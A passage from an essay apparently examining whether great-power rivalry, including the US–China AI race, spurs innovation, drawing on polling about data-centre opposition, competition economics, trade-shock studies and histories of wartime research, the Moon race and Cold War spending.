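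The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49 percent in the spring to 61 percent in June and July, while views of AI in general hardly changed. Seventy percent of adults under 30 were opposed, as were 60 percent of heavy AI users, who are more hopeful than others about what AI will do for the country. By then New York had paused permits for large data centres, and so had Texas, which is usually friendly to construction. In Taylor's terms, tensions at home had for the moment outweighed the threat abroad.

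An August poll by the research company Public First, for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, put opposition at 46 percent and support at 26. The lower figure does not show that opposition had fallen, because more than a quarter of Public First's respondents took neither side, whereas nearly everyone Gallup asked took one. Annenberg also let people say that they neither supported nor opposed a data centre, and a quarter did. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) compares data centres with nine other kinds of building, and all of them, including warehouses and power plants, did better. When Public First described the centres as serving online banking and video, 42 percent supported building more of them in America and 24 percent were opposed. When it described them as training AI models, 31 percent were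 in support and 33 percent were opposed. ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, concludes that a country "cannot lead the world in AI while opposing the infrastructure" it needs. But the poll suggests that people object partly to AI itself, and an appeal to national leadership may not persuade them.

The China argument still has some force. According to the Rainey Center, an American policy group, 66 percent of voters think it extremely or very important that Americans' personal data should not sit in data centres in China or other adversary countries. But the group also finds that voters increasingly put local concerns ahead of geopolitical ones, and people can want to keep data out of China without wanting a data centre near their own town. Annenberg asked about the race more directly and found that Americans who expect AI to harm the country's competition with China outnumber those who expect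 it to help by 38 percentage points.

Wang, citing Stanford University, puts the share of Chinese people who are optimistic about AI at 84 percent, more than double the American share. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) took its Chinese figures for 2025 from Ipsos and notes that Ipsos may not have published them. Ipsos warns that its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and affluent than the population, and people in an authoritarian state may be careful about what they tell a pollster. Those problems still do not easily explain a gap of more than 40 points. There is less evidence for comparing opinion on data centres. Public First found much less support for them in the United States than in other countries, but Chinese officials can approve a site without local support, so public opinion in China would have less effect on what gets built.

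Wang attributes the difference to what each public has heard. Beijing has presented AI mainly as a way to improve manufacturing, while the heads of American laboratories have talked about mass unemployment and possible extinction. The existence of a rival cannot explain why one public is mostly hopeful and the other mostly worried, because the two countries are each other's main rival in AI.

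## Whether rivalry between firms produces more and better innovation

Economists have disagreed since the 1940s about the second premise, that rivalry makes firms invent more and better things. They have data on patents, prices and research budgets, so the evidence is better than it is for the effect of a foreign rival on a whole society.

### Schumpeter against Arrow

The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that competition could weaken the incentive to innovate. A firm pays for research before it earns anything from it, and it recovers the money only if it can sell the result above production cost for a time. If rivals copy the product at once, the price falls to production cost and the firm loses what it spent on research. Schumpeter also expected large profits to pay for research that a struggling firm could not afford.

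Kenneth Arrow reached the opposite conclusion in 1962 because a monopolist's new product replaces profits it already earns. Suppose a new product would earn 100 for a firm that sold it alone. A monopolist that makes 60 from the old product gains only 40 by replacing it, while a newcomer gains the full 100. If the research costs 50, only the newcomer will do it. Khan (2024) gives the example of Kodak in *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*, a speech she gave as head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American antitrust agency. A Kodak engineer invented a portable digital camera in the 1970s, but the company did not rush it to market, partly to protect its existing sales.

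A monopolist can also have the stronger motive to invent, as Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982. If a monopolist earns 100 and a newcomer's product would only split the market, leaving each firm with, say, 30, the newcomer gains 30 by inventing it. The monopolist gains 70 by inventing it first, because it keeps 100 instead of falling to 30. Theory alone therefore does not settle whether competition helps, because the answer depends on what each firm earns before and after the invention, which in turn depends on how far apart the firms are.

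### Why the curve bends

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) combines the two arguments in one model. Each industry has two firms, which are either level in technology or one step apart. When the leader advances, the laggard automatically gets the leader's previous technology, so the gap never exceeds one step. The laggard can also catch up by copying, without doing any research.

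Competition affects level firms and laggards differently. Level firms that compete fiercely earn almost nothing, so each has much to gain by pulling ahead, which Aghion and colleagues call the escape-competition effect. A laggard already earns nothing, and its reward for catching up is the profit that two level firms can make. Fierce competition removes most of that profit, so the laggard does less research, as Schumpeter expected.

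The research rates follow from a short calculation. Let π be the leader's profit and h the rate at which laggards catch up by copying. Let c be the share of the leader's profit that a level firm gains by pulling ahead, which is 0.5 when level firms collude fully and 1 when they undercut each other until neither makes a profit. A level firm then advances at the rate

a = √(h² + 2cπ) − h

and a laggard's own research moves it forward at the rate

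b = √(h² + a² + 2π) − h − a

A higher c raises a, which lowers b because a appears in the second formula. In the table, π is 0.4 and h is 0.3.

| | Weak competition | Stronger competition | Fiercest competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit of each level firm, as a share of a leader's | 50% | 22% | 0% |
| Steps a year by each level firm | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Steps a year by a laggard's research | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
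| Share of time the firms are level | 44% | 33% | 28% |
| Steps a year in the whole industry, copying included | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Competition makes one of two evenly matched firms take the lead sooner and makes lagging firms catch up later, so the industry spends more time with one firm ahead, when competition discourages research. As competition increases, total progress therefore first rises and then falls, following an inverted U.

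In this example the bend is slight, and it disappears if copying is much easier or much harder. Progress rises with competition throughout if h is above about 0.42, and falls throughout if h is below about 0.12. Competition helps most where laggards can catch up easily and rarely stay behind for long.

Aghion and colleagues tested the model on 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They counted the firms' American patents, weighted each by how often later patents cited it, and took low profit margins as a sign of strong competition. Patenting rose as margins narrowed to about 5 percent of sales, then fell as they narrowed further. About half the observations lay on each side of the peak.

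A successful invention can reduce competition, which would distort the result. To get round this, Aghion and colleagues used changes in competition that came from privatisations under Margaret Thatcher, the European single market and rulings by the British merger authority, and the curve had the same shape. As the model predicts, the curve was also higher and steeper in industries where firms were close in productivity. They had far less data on research spending than on patents, and when they used it instead, the shape was similar but not statistically significant.

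Hashmi (2013), in a second paper titled *Competition and Innovation*, found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation among listed American manufacturing firms. He used changes in exchange rates, which expose some industries to more foreign competition than others. The same model could produce both the British and American results if British firms were closer to one another in technology than American firms, but Hashmi adds that differences in the data could also explain the different results.

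Griffith and Van Reenen (2021) review the later tests in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*. French, Swiss, Dutch and South African data support the curve, while Swedish and Japanese data cast doubt on it. They judge that the curve has held up reasonably well, and that competition on average does more good than harm to innovation. Griffith co-wrote the 2005 paper, so their verdict is not neutral, though the review lists the contrary studies. The curve is a poor guide to any one industry, because nobody knows in advance where its peak lies.

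### When only one firm can win

A firm that falls behind in the model can catch up, unlike in a patent race, where the first to file gets the right to exclude everyone else. Economists have long worried that patent races attract too many entrants.

Suppose a patent is worth 100, which is also its total benefit to society. Each laboratory that tries for it spends 20 and has a 50 percent chance of success, independently of the others. If several succeed, chance decides which one files first.

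| Laboratories | Chance that at least one succeeds | Expected profit of each | Expected benefit minus all costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 75% | 17.5 | 35 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 9.2 | 27.5 |
| 4 | 93.8% | 3.4 | 13.8 |
| 5 | 96.9% | −0.6 | −3.1 |

Society does best with two laboratories, but four will enter, because the fourth still expects a small profit. The fourth spends 20 and adds only 6.25 to society's expected benefit. The rest of its expected income comes from prizes that another laboratory would have won, which economists call business stealing.

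The answer changes if the discovery has spillovers. If it is worth 400 to society and the patent still earns 100, the fourth laboratory adds 25 in social value and costs 20, so four laboratories is the right number. Griffith and Van Reenen report that most empirical studies find such spillovers to be larger than business stealing, so firms on the whole do too little research. The economist Vivek Bhattacharya studied a contest, the US Navy's programme for small research firms, and estimated that letting more firms into the prototype stage would have improved both the inventions and the net benefit to society.

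A race can also lower quality. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein tested this in *Race to the Bottom* (2025), using structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional structures of proteins. Researchers deposit the structures they solve in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records objective measures of each structure's quality. The first team to publish gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein estimated how promising each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure. More promising proteins attracted more teams, which finished faster and produced worse structures.

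The pattern was weaker among scientists in large publicly funded consortia, whose jobs depended less on publishing first. This suggests that haste caused it, not that promising proteins were harder to solve. The most important problems therefore got the most hurried work. The incentive to be first may also lead AI developers to shorten the tests they run before a release.

How the winner uses its results also matters. In 1998 the company Celera set out to sequence the human genome before the publicly funded Human Genome Project. This rivalry clearly sped up research, as the public project brought its own deadline forward by two years. But Celera sold access to its data and restricted what buyers could do with them. Its control over the data for a gene ended when the public project sequenced the same gene, within two years.

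Heidi Williams, in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), compared Celera's genes with genes that had been public from the start. Later research and product development were 20 to 30 percent lower on Celera's genes, and the gap persisted after the restrictions ended. A firm can therefore speed up a discovery and then slow later work that builds on it. The harm depends on the kind of claim, however, because Williams found in later work with Bhaven Sampat that ordinary gene patents had little effect on further research.

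### Whether foreign competitors make firms invent

Two teams of economists used the rapid growth of Chinese exports after the early 1990s to test how foreign competition affects innovation, and they reached opposite conclusions. The growth should be a good test because its causes had little to do with American or European laboratories.

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation*, matched American patents to listed firms and followed the firms from 1991 to 2007. Imports can rise because American customers are buying more, so they used China's exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the part of import growth that came from changes in China. For each percentage point of an industry's market that Chinese imports gained, its firms' global sales fell by about 0.8 percent, their research spending by about 1 percent and their stock-market value by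 about 1.7 percent. Patents fell roughly in line with sales, and fell most among firms that were initially less profitable. Patenting by universities and governments, which do not compete with imports, did not show a similar decline in the same fields.

The result depends on how one treats the computer industry, where American patents and Chinese imports were both growing fast. Patents and imports appear to rise together unless one controls for trends that began before the imports arrived. Autor and colleagues control for those trends, and they get the same result with two other ways of isolating the effect of Chinese imports.

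*Trade Induced Technical Change* (Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen, 2016) covers 12 European countries between 1996 and 2007. It found that the firms most exposed to Chinese imports became more innovative and more productive, and increased their use of information technology. Part of the evidence comes from the removal of textile quotas after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001.

In *On “Trade Induced Technical Change”*, Campbell and Mau (2020) dispute Bloom and colleagues' patent result. Many firms had no patents in some years, and since zero has no logarithm, Bloom and colleagues added one to every count. Between 2000 and 2005, average patents per firm fell from 0.72 to 0.042 in the textile industries most exposed to China and from 1.97 to 0.11 in the others. Both fell 94 percent, mostly because patent offices had not yet processed the latest applications. After adding one, the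 fall is 39 percent for the exposed firms and 63 percent for the others, so the exposed firms seem to have done much better.

Bloom and colleagues also used a statistical method for counts that does not require adding one to the number of patents. Campbell and Mau found that Bloom's team had mistakenly added it anyway and had made other coding errors. With the errors corrected, the link between Chinese competition and patents was either statistically insignificant or negative. The Review of Economic Studies published the criticism in 2021 alongside *A Reply to Campbell and Mau* by Bloom, Draca and van Reenen (2021). ITIF, which had cited the original finding, told its readers about the errors. The criticism does not affect the findings on productivity and information technology, but the evidence that Chinese imports made Europeans invent more is now weak.

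Autor's team suggests that both findings could be true, as do Griffith and Van Reenen. European markets were less competitive in the 1990s, so extra competition would have moved firms up the rising side of the curve, while American firms were already past the peak. Van Reenen co-wrote the European study. If Campbell and Mau are right about the patents, the two findings conflict much less.

The kind of competitor may matter more than its nationality. According to the University of Michigan's *Innovation gets a boost with the right competition*, Xiaoyang Li and Yue Maggie Zhou found that American manufacturers spent more on research and won more patents when imports from high-wage countries increased. Firms in those countries probably compete more on new products than on low prices, which would fit the idea that close rivals push each other to do more research. Chinese AI laboratories now resemble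 close rivals more than the textile mills of 2001, so the American patent losses are an uncertain guide to the laboratories' effect on American AI firms.

### The dispute over national champions

Governments that fear a foreign rival often protect a large domestic company, or national champion, so that it can match the rival's size. This puts the first premise in conflict with the second.

Khan's main example against national champions is Boeing, which became the only American maker of large airliners in 1997, when it bought McDonnell Douglas after an FTC review. She argues that Boeing then innovated more slowly, treated its engineers as a cost, and spent less on research than its only rival, Airbus. Beijing could also use Boeing as leverage over the American government, since China tied its aircraft orders to American policy.

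But Airbus is a national champion too. The Lexington Institute's *Lina Khan’s “National Champions” Canard* (2024) quotes a reply in which Dorothy Robyn, a former adviser to President Clinton, calls it a prime example of the European strategy. Khan says that the champions of Japan and Europe fell behind and are long forgotten, which is untrue of Airbus. The case is better evidence that a firm without a domestic rival can decay than that state support always fails.

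The history of the telephone monopoly AT&T fits both Schumpeter's argument and Arrow's. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes how AT&T's profits paid for Bell Labs, whose inventions led to semiconductors, lasers and solar cells, as Schumpeter would have expected. But AT&T also held back an answering machine and a speakerphone because it feared they would hurt its existing business, as Arrow would have expected. In 1956 an antitrust settlement made it license more than 7,800 patents free of charge and barred it from other industries. Economists later found that follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15 percent, much of it in small and medium-sized companies.

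Slater (2025) used the same case in *Unleashing Innovation the American Way*, when she ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Trump. She cited Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, who said the settlement enabled independent chip makers to get started. AT&T later fought its break-up in the 1980s partly by claiming that it would make America lose the Cold War. "National champions are too often national chokepoints," she said. Slater and Khan agreed despite serving opposed administrations, but their shared view did not last as policy under Slater, who left the department in early 2026, according to Global Competition Review.

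Their opponents reply that modern technology needs enormous firms. The Lexington Institute points out that one chip factory can cost $20 billion and argues that only large companies have the means and the motive to develop AI. R Street, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, uses the same argument to oppose the government's lawsuits to break up Google and Meta, noting that the largest technology firms had committed $320 billion to AI in 2025. It also warns that Xerox, the American pioneer of photocopying, lost its market to Japanese companies after a long antitrust case. Copiers became cheaper for American customers, but the United States lost its lead in the industry.

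Antitrust cases forced both AT&T and Xerox to license their patents. American start-ups gained most from AT&T's transistor, while Japanese manufacturers gained most from Xerox's copier. Antitrust law can open a market without deciding which country's firms will enter it, so an official who cares about national capability has to ask whose firms are ready to enter. In September 2025, the judge in the Google search case declined to break up the company and instead ordered it to share some of its data with competitors.

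A laboratory's need for tens of billions of dollars is an argument for large firms, but it is an argument for a single firm only if the market cannot support several. Mitsuru Igami and Kosuke Uetake studied hard-disk manufacturers between 1996 and 2016, as the industry shrank to three firms. They estimated that innovation rises with each additional firm up to three, then roughly levels off. Ronald Goettler and Brett Gordon estimated that Intel would have innovated about 4 percent more without competition from AMD, but that higher prices would have left customers worse off. These studies, which Griffith and Van Reenen summarise, support keeping several large firms rather than protecting a single champion, except perhaps in industries like processors, where a seller of durable goods has to persuade its existing customers to upgrade.

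### AI developers as competitors

AI laboratories look like the level firms in the model. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about a year passed before another company clearly matched it. By 2026, Arbel and Tokson observe, laboratories were changing places on the leaderboards every month. Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index found that the score gap between the best and tenth-best models on a popular leaderboard had fallen from 11.9 to 5.4 percent in a year.

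Frequent changes of lead are weaker evidence of fast progress than they seem. If four equally good laboratories each release two models a year at different times, the lead can change hands eight times without any of them speeding up. The changes do show that no laboratory has been able to shut the others out. DeepSeek's four-month reconstruction of OpenAI's reasoning method, described earlier, also suggests this. In the model's terms, h is high, which is the condition under which more competition keeps raising the pace.

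Google's history fits Arrow's argument. Its researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and it announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021. But it had not opened such a system to the general public when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It launched its own chatbot a few months later. A chatbot that answers questions threatens Google's income from advertisements beside search results. Google's managers gave a different reason for waiting, which was that wrong answers could damage the company's reputation. If that was the real reason, competition made Google less cautious as well as less complacent.

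Prices have fallen steeply. In January 2025 DeepSeek offered its reasoning model at $2.19 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. In June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of a later model, o3, by 80 percent. Lower prices benefit customers directly, but whether they also help research depends on how much the laboratories can still earn, which is Schumpeter's question. Price wars in Chinese manufacturing have shown how thin margins can get. So far investors and the profits of older businesses have paid for much of the research. This funding doesn't require an AI model to earn back its cost this year, but it depends on the belief that some model eventually will.

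Competing firms spend some of their money on duplicate work. Corrigan names six companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) that for years concentrated on building ever larger language models. He warns of a "digital monoculture" whose members share the same blind spots, a danger for resilience as well as for invention. In the patent-race example, parallel attempts were valuable because each had an independent chance of success. Laboratories that all pursue one method tend to fail together, so another one adds less than the table suggests, and less than a laboratory that tries something different.

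Corrigan suggests that a more varied American industry might have produced its own DeepSeek. This is hard to establish because, as he also writes, American export controls give Chinese developers a strong reason to find disruptive methods. A well-supplied American start-up would not have had that reason.

In May 2025 he expected the industry to become less competitive, since the large companies control computing power, data and the channels through which customers get AI products. That has not happened yet for models, and the arrival of Moonshot's Kimi K3 near the frontier suggests that newcomers can still catch up. But smaller laboratories rent computing power from the largest American technology companies, which also compete with them. OpenAI and Anthropic both depend heavily on such suppliers, which are also investors in them. A supplier could raise a laboratory's costs or favour its own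 models long before the number of firms on a leaderboard fell, so a merger authority that waited for that number to reach three would act too late.

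## What the Second World War, the Moon race and the arms race left in the economy

The third premise is that a race leaves a country with industry that stays useful afterwards. Past races between states are the best test of this because enough time has passed to see what survived. Governments also kept records of the firms and universities they paid, so economists can compare places that got the money with similar places that did not.

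### Wartime research contracts

In June 1940, a year and a half before the United States entered the war, the engineer Vannevar Bush persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a committee to fund military research. A year later it became part of a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). Until then, the federal government had paid for very little research outside agriculture. By 1945 OSRD had signed more than 2,200 contracts with firms and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars, for work on subjects including radar, penicillin, jet propulsion and computing. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the share before the war or in recent years.

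Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, matched these contracts to the resulting patents. They defined a cluster as one field of technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. For each cluster, they calculated the share of patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that OSRD had funded, then tracked patenting from 1930 to 1970.

Until 1940, patenting grew at the same rate in clusters with large and small shares of OSRD-funded patents. It surged during the war where OSRD was most active, dropped back when the contracts ended, and then rose for the rest of the period. Gross and Sampat estimate that if two clusters were alike before the war, but OSRD paid for 5 percent of wartime patents in one and 10 percent in the other, the second filed 20 percent more patents a year by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970. The most heavily funded clusters filed 40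 to 50 percent more than clusters with no OSRD patents.

Middlesex County is the most famous case. OSRD put its main radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a sister laboratory at Harvard. Communications patents in the county rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back to their old level, and by 1965 had reached more than ten times that level. The county became home to the Route 128 technology district.

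This comparison would mislead if OSRD had picked places and technologies that were about to boom anyway. Gross and Sampat argue that OSRD chose projects that could help win the war and gave little thought to what civilians might buy later. For example, it put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because rockets looked like weapons for a future war. The equal growth before 1940 supports their argument. Electronics would still have grown after 1945 without OSRD, though perhaps in other counties.

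Gross and Sampat also looked for the reason the growth lasted, and found that other firms had gathered in the clusters. Companies moved in from elsewhere and new ones started up, until places that one company had dominated had many companies filing patents. The effect was about twice as large near a leading research university. Patents that cited OSRD inventions did not account for the lasting growth, and neither did patents by OSRD's own contractors. Clusters where the government paid for little research after the war grew about as much as clusters where it paid for a lot.

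Jobs seem to have followed the wartime research. In electrical and electronic manufacturing, industries with OSRD patents in their county had roughly 90 percent more employees in 1980 than those without. Gross and Sampat are less confident in this result because they have no comparable employment data from before the war.

Andrew Garin and Jonathan Rothbaum, whose work Gross and Sampat cite, found that counties where the government had financed wartime factories had more manufacturing jobs and higher incomes for decades. Most of these counties were far from big cities because officials wanted to avoid congestion and enemy attack.

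This is good evidence that race spending can leave lasting industry in a place, but weaker evidence of a gain for the whole country. Clusters with little OSRD money patented less after the war, which suggests that some of the growth elsewhere came at their expense. Nearly all the effect occurred in the 5 percent of counties that had patented most in the 1930s. Senator Harley Kilgore complained during the war that OSRD was concentrating money on big companies and a few universities, and Gross and Sampat think he was right to worry about the consequences.

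In the fields that the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) funded most heavily, patenting grew over 50 percent more in the United States than in Britain and France. But Germany had occupied France, and the war had nearly bankrupted Britain, so we can't infer from either country what America would have done without OSRD. Much of OSRD's radar work also started from a British invention, the cavity magnetron, which a British mission brought to Washington in 1940. The United States, which had intact factories and money to spend, got most of the industry that followed.

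Before OSRD, the US government had never paid for much outside research, so it could expect large returns from its first big programme. Gross and Sampat warn that today's innovation system is larger, better developed and more global.

### How to measure a Moon race

NASA, the American space agency, spent on a far larger scale. Its budget rose from about $7 billion in 1961 to $51 billion in 1966, in 2021 dollars, and its contractors employed nearly 377,000 people at the peak. NASA chose firms that were already good at what it needed, so economists measuring the effect of this spending have to account for growth that might have happened without it.

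*Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023) avoids this problem by using the CIA's secret Cold War estimates of Soviet space technology, since declassified. Soviet engineers had to solve the same technical problems as the Americans but had no access to American firms, so their choices reflect what spaceflight required rather than where American industry was strong.

Kantor and Whalley compared the technical vocabulary in these estimates with the text of American patents from before 1958. They counted an industry in a given county as space-capable if its patents were more similar to the Soviet programme than the median. The method only works if NASA later spent more in these places, which it did.

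They then compared three differences at once, across time, places and industries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that aircraft and electronics output grew by 60 percent in capable places and 20 percent in others. The 40-point gap might come from NASA or from a general advantage that capable places have. Suppose also that other industries, from which NASA bought very little, grew by 15 percent in capable places and 10 percent elsewhere. The general advantage would then account for 5 points, leaving 35 to attribute to the Moon race.

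The data cover 19 industries in 86 urban counties from 1947 to 1992. Capable and less capable places had followed the same path before 1958. The results hardly changed when Kantor and Whalley accounted for military spending, education, the number of scientists and the number of IBM mainframes in a county.

The contractors' industries grew by 35 to 50 percent in employment, value added (sales minus the cost of materials) and capital, according to Kantor in the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), an interview about the final version of the study. But the growth did not extend to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties.

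Productivity, the output that firms get from a given amount of labour and capital, did not measurably rise even among the contractors, and the 2023 estimates are close to zero. Whalley pointed out that new general-purpose technologies often take decades to raise productivity, so the team followed the data to 1992, but the effects were not much larger in the late 1980s than in the 1960s. Inventors in space industries did move to the places with NASA work, but too few moved to make the national effect differ much from the local one.

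Kantor's explanation is that the Moon programme combined existing ideas and sped up their development, but produced few advances in basic knowledge. The way NASA worked probably contributed. Dieter Grau, who was in charge of quality at its Marshall centre, wanted contractors to replace mass production, which accepted some errors, with error-free craftsmanship, because astronauts' lives depended on it. Learning to build a dozen flawless rockets taught a company little about making consumer goods such as washing machines more cheaply.

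### Why the estimate fell from 1.6 to 0.3

Kantor and Whalley measure the gain as a fiscal multiplier, the extra output from each extra dollar of public spending. Their estimate changed greatly between versions, and people still quote the old ones. Gross and Sampat, citing a 2022 draft, describe a large multiplier and faster productivity growth. By July 2023, Kantor and Whalley no longer found a productivity gain and put the multiplier at about 1.6. They called the effects "meaningful", but no better than those of ordinary government spending.

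The journal version of *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) calls the effects "only modest", and Whalley put the multiplier at about 0.3 in the interview. Florida State University, Kantor's employer, reports the same figure and compares it with 0.6 to 0.8 for government spending in general. The 2023 paper used a higher benchmark of 1.8, which is typical of studies that compare regions. The published figure of 0.3 is the one to use, and it is low by either standard.

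Kantor and Whalley did not explain the change in the published highlights of the interview, but their 2023 method may partly explain it. They estimated the rise in value added, converted it into total output, and divided by the rise in NASA spending. Total output includes materials, so the aluminium in an aircraft counts once when the smelter sells it and again when the aircraft maker does. In American manufacturing at the time, value added was a little under half of total output, so without the conversion a multiplier of 1.6 would fall to about 0.75. If the new figure counts value added alone, the remaining fall to 0.3 must come from a smaller estimated gain in value added, a larger estimated rise in NASA spending, or both.

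The 2023 paper also reports a return of 77 percent a year on NASA's contracts, calculated from the same output estimates as the multiplier of 1.6. That return now needs to be recalculated before anyone relies on it.

A multiplier of 0.3 is surprisingly small, because a dollar's worth of rocket parts is itself a dollar of output. Probably either much of the NASA work replaced other work that the same engineers and machinists would have done, or contractors bought many of their parts from elsewhere. Visitors to a NASA contractor in 1965 would have seen thousands of new jobs, but not the work that those people had stopped doing.

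Kantor and Whalley's method compares places, however, so it misses any benefit that reached every place equally. If NASA's orders made electronic components cheaper for a bank in Ohio and a bank in Oregon alike, comparing the two counties would show no effect. The study also leaves out NASA's own research centres, the universities it funded and everything outside manufacturing. Kantor and Whalley therefore treated their 2023 estimates as a lower bound. The Moon race probably did not transform the regions that won the contracts, but its effect on the country as a whole is less certain.

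Whalley advises governments to value such a programme by how much they want its mission to succeed. By that measure, the Moon landing may have been worth the money, because its main purpose was to beat the Soviet Union.

### Whether research needs a military rival

Governments in a race with a military rival also fund research that is not tied to any single project. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, examined whether this public money replaces research that companies would have paid for themselves. They used data on industries in the rich countries of the OECD and on individual French firms.

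A simple comparison would mislead, because governments may favour industries that are thriving or ones that are in trouble. Moretti and his colleagues therefore used changes in defence research that they could predict from a country's wider military effort, which does not usually depend on how a single industry is doing.

A 10 percent increase in government-funded research led companies in the same industry to spend 5 to 6 percent more of their own money on research, according to Moretti and colleagues' 2019 working paper. If the government spends $20 million and firms spend $100 million, an extra $2 million from the government leads firms to spend an extra $5 million to $6 million. The additional private research also raised productivity, so defence money can build a country's research base.

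Companies in the same industry abroad also spent more, so a country that pays for defence research shares part of the benefit with others. The OECD countries were mostly allies, so this was less of a worry than it would be between the United States and China.

Moretti and his colleagues used defence budgets to learn about public research in general, because those budgets change for reasons unrelated to business. They do not show that the military had to be the customer. The same money might have done as much, or more, in a civilian programme.

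In *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025) used the history of US federal research budgets since the Second World War to identify changes that did not result from the state of the economy. They then traced business productivity over the following years. Civilian research raised it strongly, but they found no comparable gain from defence research.

ITIF's *CHIPS Act Could Boost US Productivity* (2025) reports an estimated return on civilian research of 140 to 210 percent. This means, roughly, that a dollar of research adds well over a dollar to output every year once its effects have come through. Fieldhouse and Mertens also found that past budget cuts fell mostly on defence research, and they expect cuts to civilian research to do more damage.

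Fieldhouse and Mertens's result can be reconciled with that of Moretti's team. Moretti's team compared many industries and countries, and could detect a modest effect of defence research on the industries that received it. Fieldhouse and Mertens looked for an effect on the whole American economy, where large changes in defence research have been rare and many other things were happening, so they may have missed a small gain. Weapons research also has results that productivity statistics do not measure, such as a submarine that is harder to find.

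Some of the best-performing civilian research money was spent because of international rivalry. The American budget counts NASA as civilian, although the Moon race was the most openly competitive programme of the period. Congress also more than doubled the budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, in the year after Sputnik. The results of civilian programmes are therefore weaker evidence that a country can get the benefits of research without an enemy.

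Medical research is a clearer case. The budget of the National Institutes of Health grew from about $8 million in 1947 to more than $1 billion in 1966. Campaigners such as Mary Lasker won that money by talking about cancer and heart disease, and the Soviet Union had little to do with it. Legislatures can therefore be persuaded to pay for research without an enemy. This matters when estimating what would have happened without a race, because a country that can raise research money for its own reasons does not need to spend it on what a military rival makes urgent.

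### The Soviet side

The losing side of the race also built laboratories. The Soviet government founded or enlarged dozens of science cities, towns devoted to research on nuclear physics, rockets, electronics and other subjects. Many were closed to outsiders. The Soviet state had funded them, and their budgets collapsed after it dissolved in 1991.

*The Long-Run Effects of R&D Place-Based Policies* (2022), by Helena Schweiger, Alexander Stepanov and Paolo Zacchia, compares science cities with Russian towns that were similar when the government chose the sites. The science cities now have more educated people, more skilled jobs and higher incomes, and their inhabitants file more patents, as Gross and Sampat also note. Some of the difference may come from unrecorded advantages of the sites.

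The finding matters for the third premise because science cities pass much the same test as Middlesex County. Decades later they are still ahead of comparable places, yet the country that built them fell behind and then broke up. The physicists who moved to a science city would otherwise have worked in Leningrad or Kharkiv, and the concrete would have gone into something else. A richer town near a closed laboratory therefore doesn't show that the nation gained from the spending, and neither does an American county with a busy technology park.

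The Soviet Union also spent a much larger share of its output on the arms race than the United States, which spent about 6 percent in the mid-1980s. How much larger is uncertain, because the Soviet state kept the figures secret. Few people believed its published defence budget, which until 1989 was about 20 billion roubles, or a few percent of output. That year Mikhail Gorbachev announced a figure of 77 billion roubles, about 8 percent of output. The CIA's estimates rose from 6–8 percent in the early 1970s to 11–13 percent in 1976 and about 15–17 percent by the late 1980s. Some Soviet economists and Western critics of the CIA thought the true figure was 20 percent or more.

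The CIA raised its estimate of Soviet defence spending in 1976 because it had learned that Soviet weapons cost about twice as much in roubles as it had assumed, not because it had found more tanks. This meant that, even after forty years of racing, the defence industry was much less efficient than analysts had believed. Many people in the West had thought of it as the one part of the Soviet economy that worked well.

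The Soviet burden was heavy in any case, because a country with half its rival's output has to give up twice the share to match the rival's spending. Hoffman's example of two rulers with unequal costs, described earlier, predicts that the weaker side will reduce its effort. The Soviet leaders did not do so until the late 1980s, which left less for consumers and civilian industry.

In a 1995 study of the Soviet economy's decline, William Easterly and Stanley Fischer found only tentative evidence that defence spending contributed. They put more weight on how little extra output Soviet industry got from each new machine. With the same planning system, the economy might have stagnated even if the country had spent less on weapons. A later section covers its difficulty in getting new technology out of the laboratory and into ordinary factories.

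### The bill for nuclear weapons

The United States could afford its part of the arms race more easily, but its nuclear weapons still cost nearly $5.5 trillion in 1996 dollars from 1940 to 1996, according to *Atomic Audit*, a 1998 Brookings study edited by Stephen Schwartz. Including the future cost of dismantling them and cleaning up the waste, the total was about $5.8 trillion. Adjusted for inflation, this is around a thousand times what OSRD spent.

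Building the bombs accounted for only about 7 percent of US spending on nuclear weapons. More than half went on the aircraft, missiles, submarines and bases needed to deliver them. Some of this spending helped civilian industry. The most common type of power reactor today descends from the one that the US Navy developed for submarines, and the Boeing 707 airliner came from the same prototype as an Air Force tanker.

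Other parts of the legacy are liabilities. The Hanford plant in Washington state made plutonium until the late 1980s and left tanks of radioactive waste that the government is still cleaning up.

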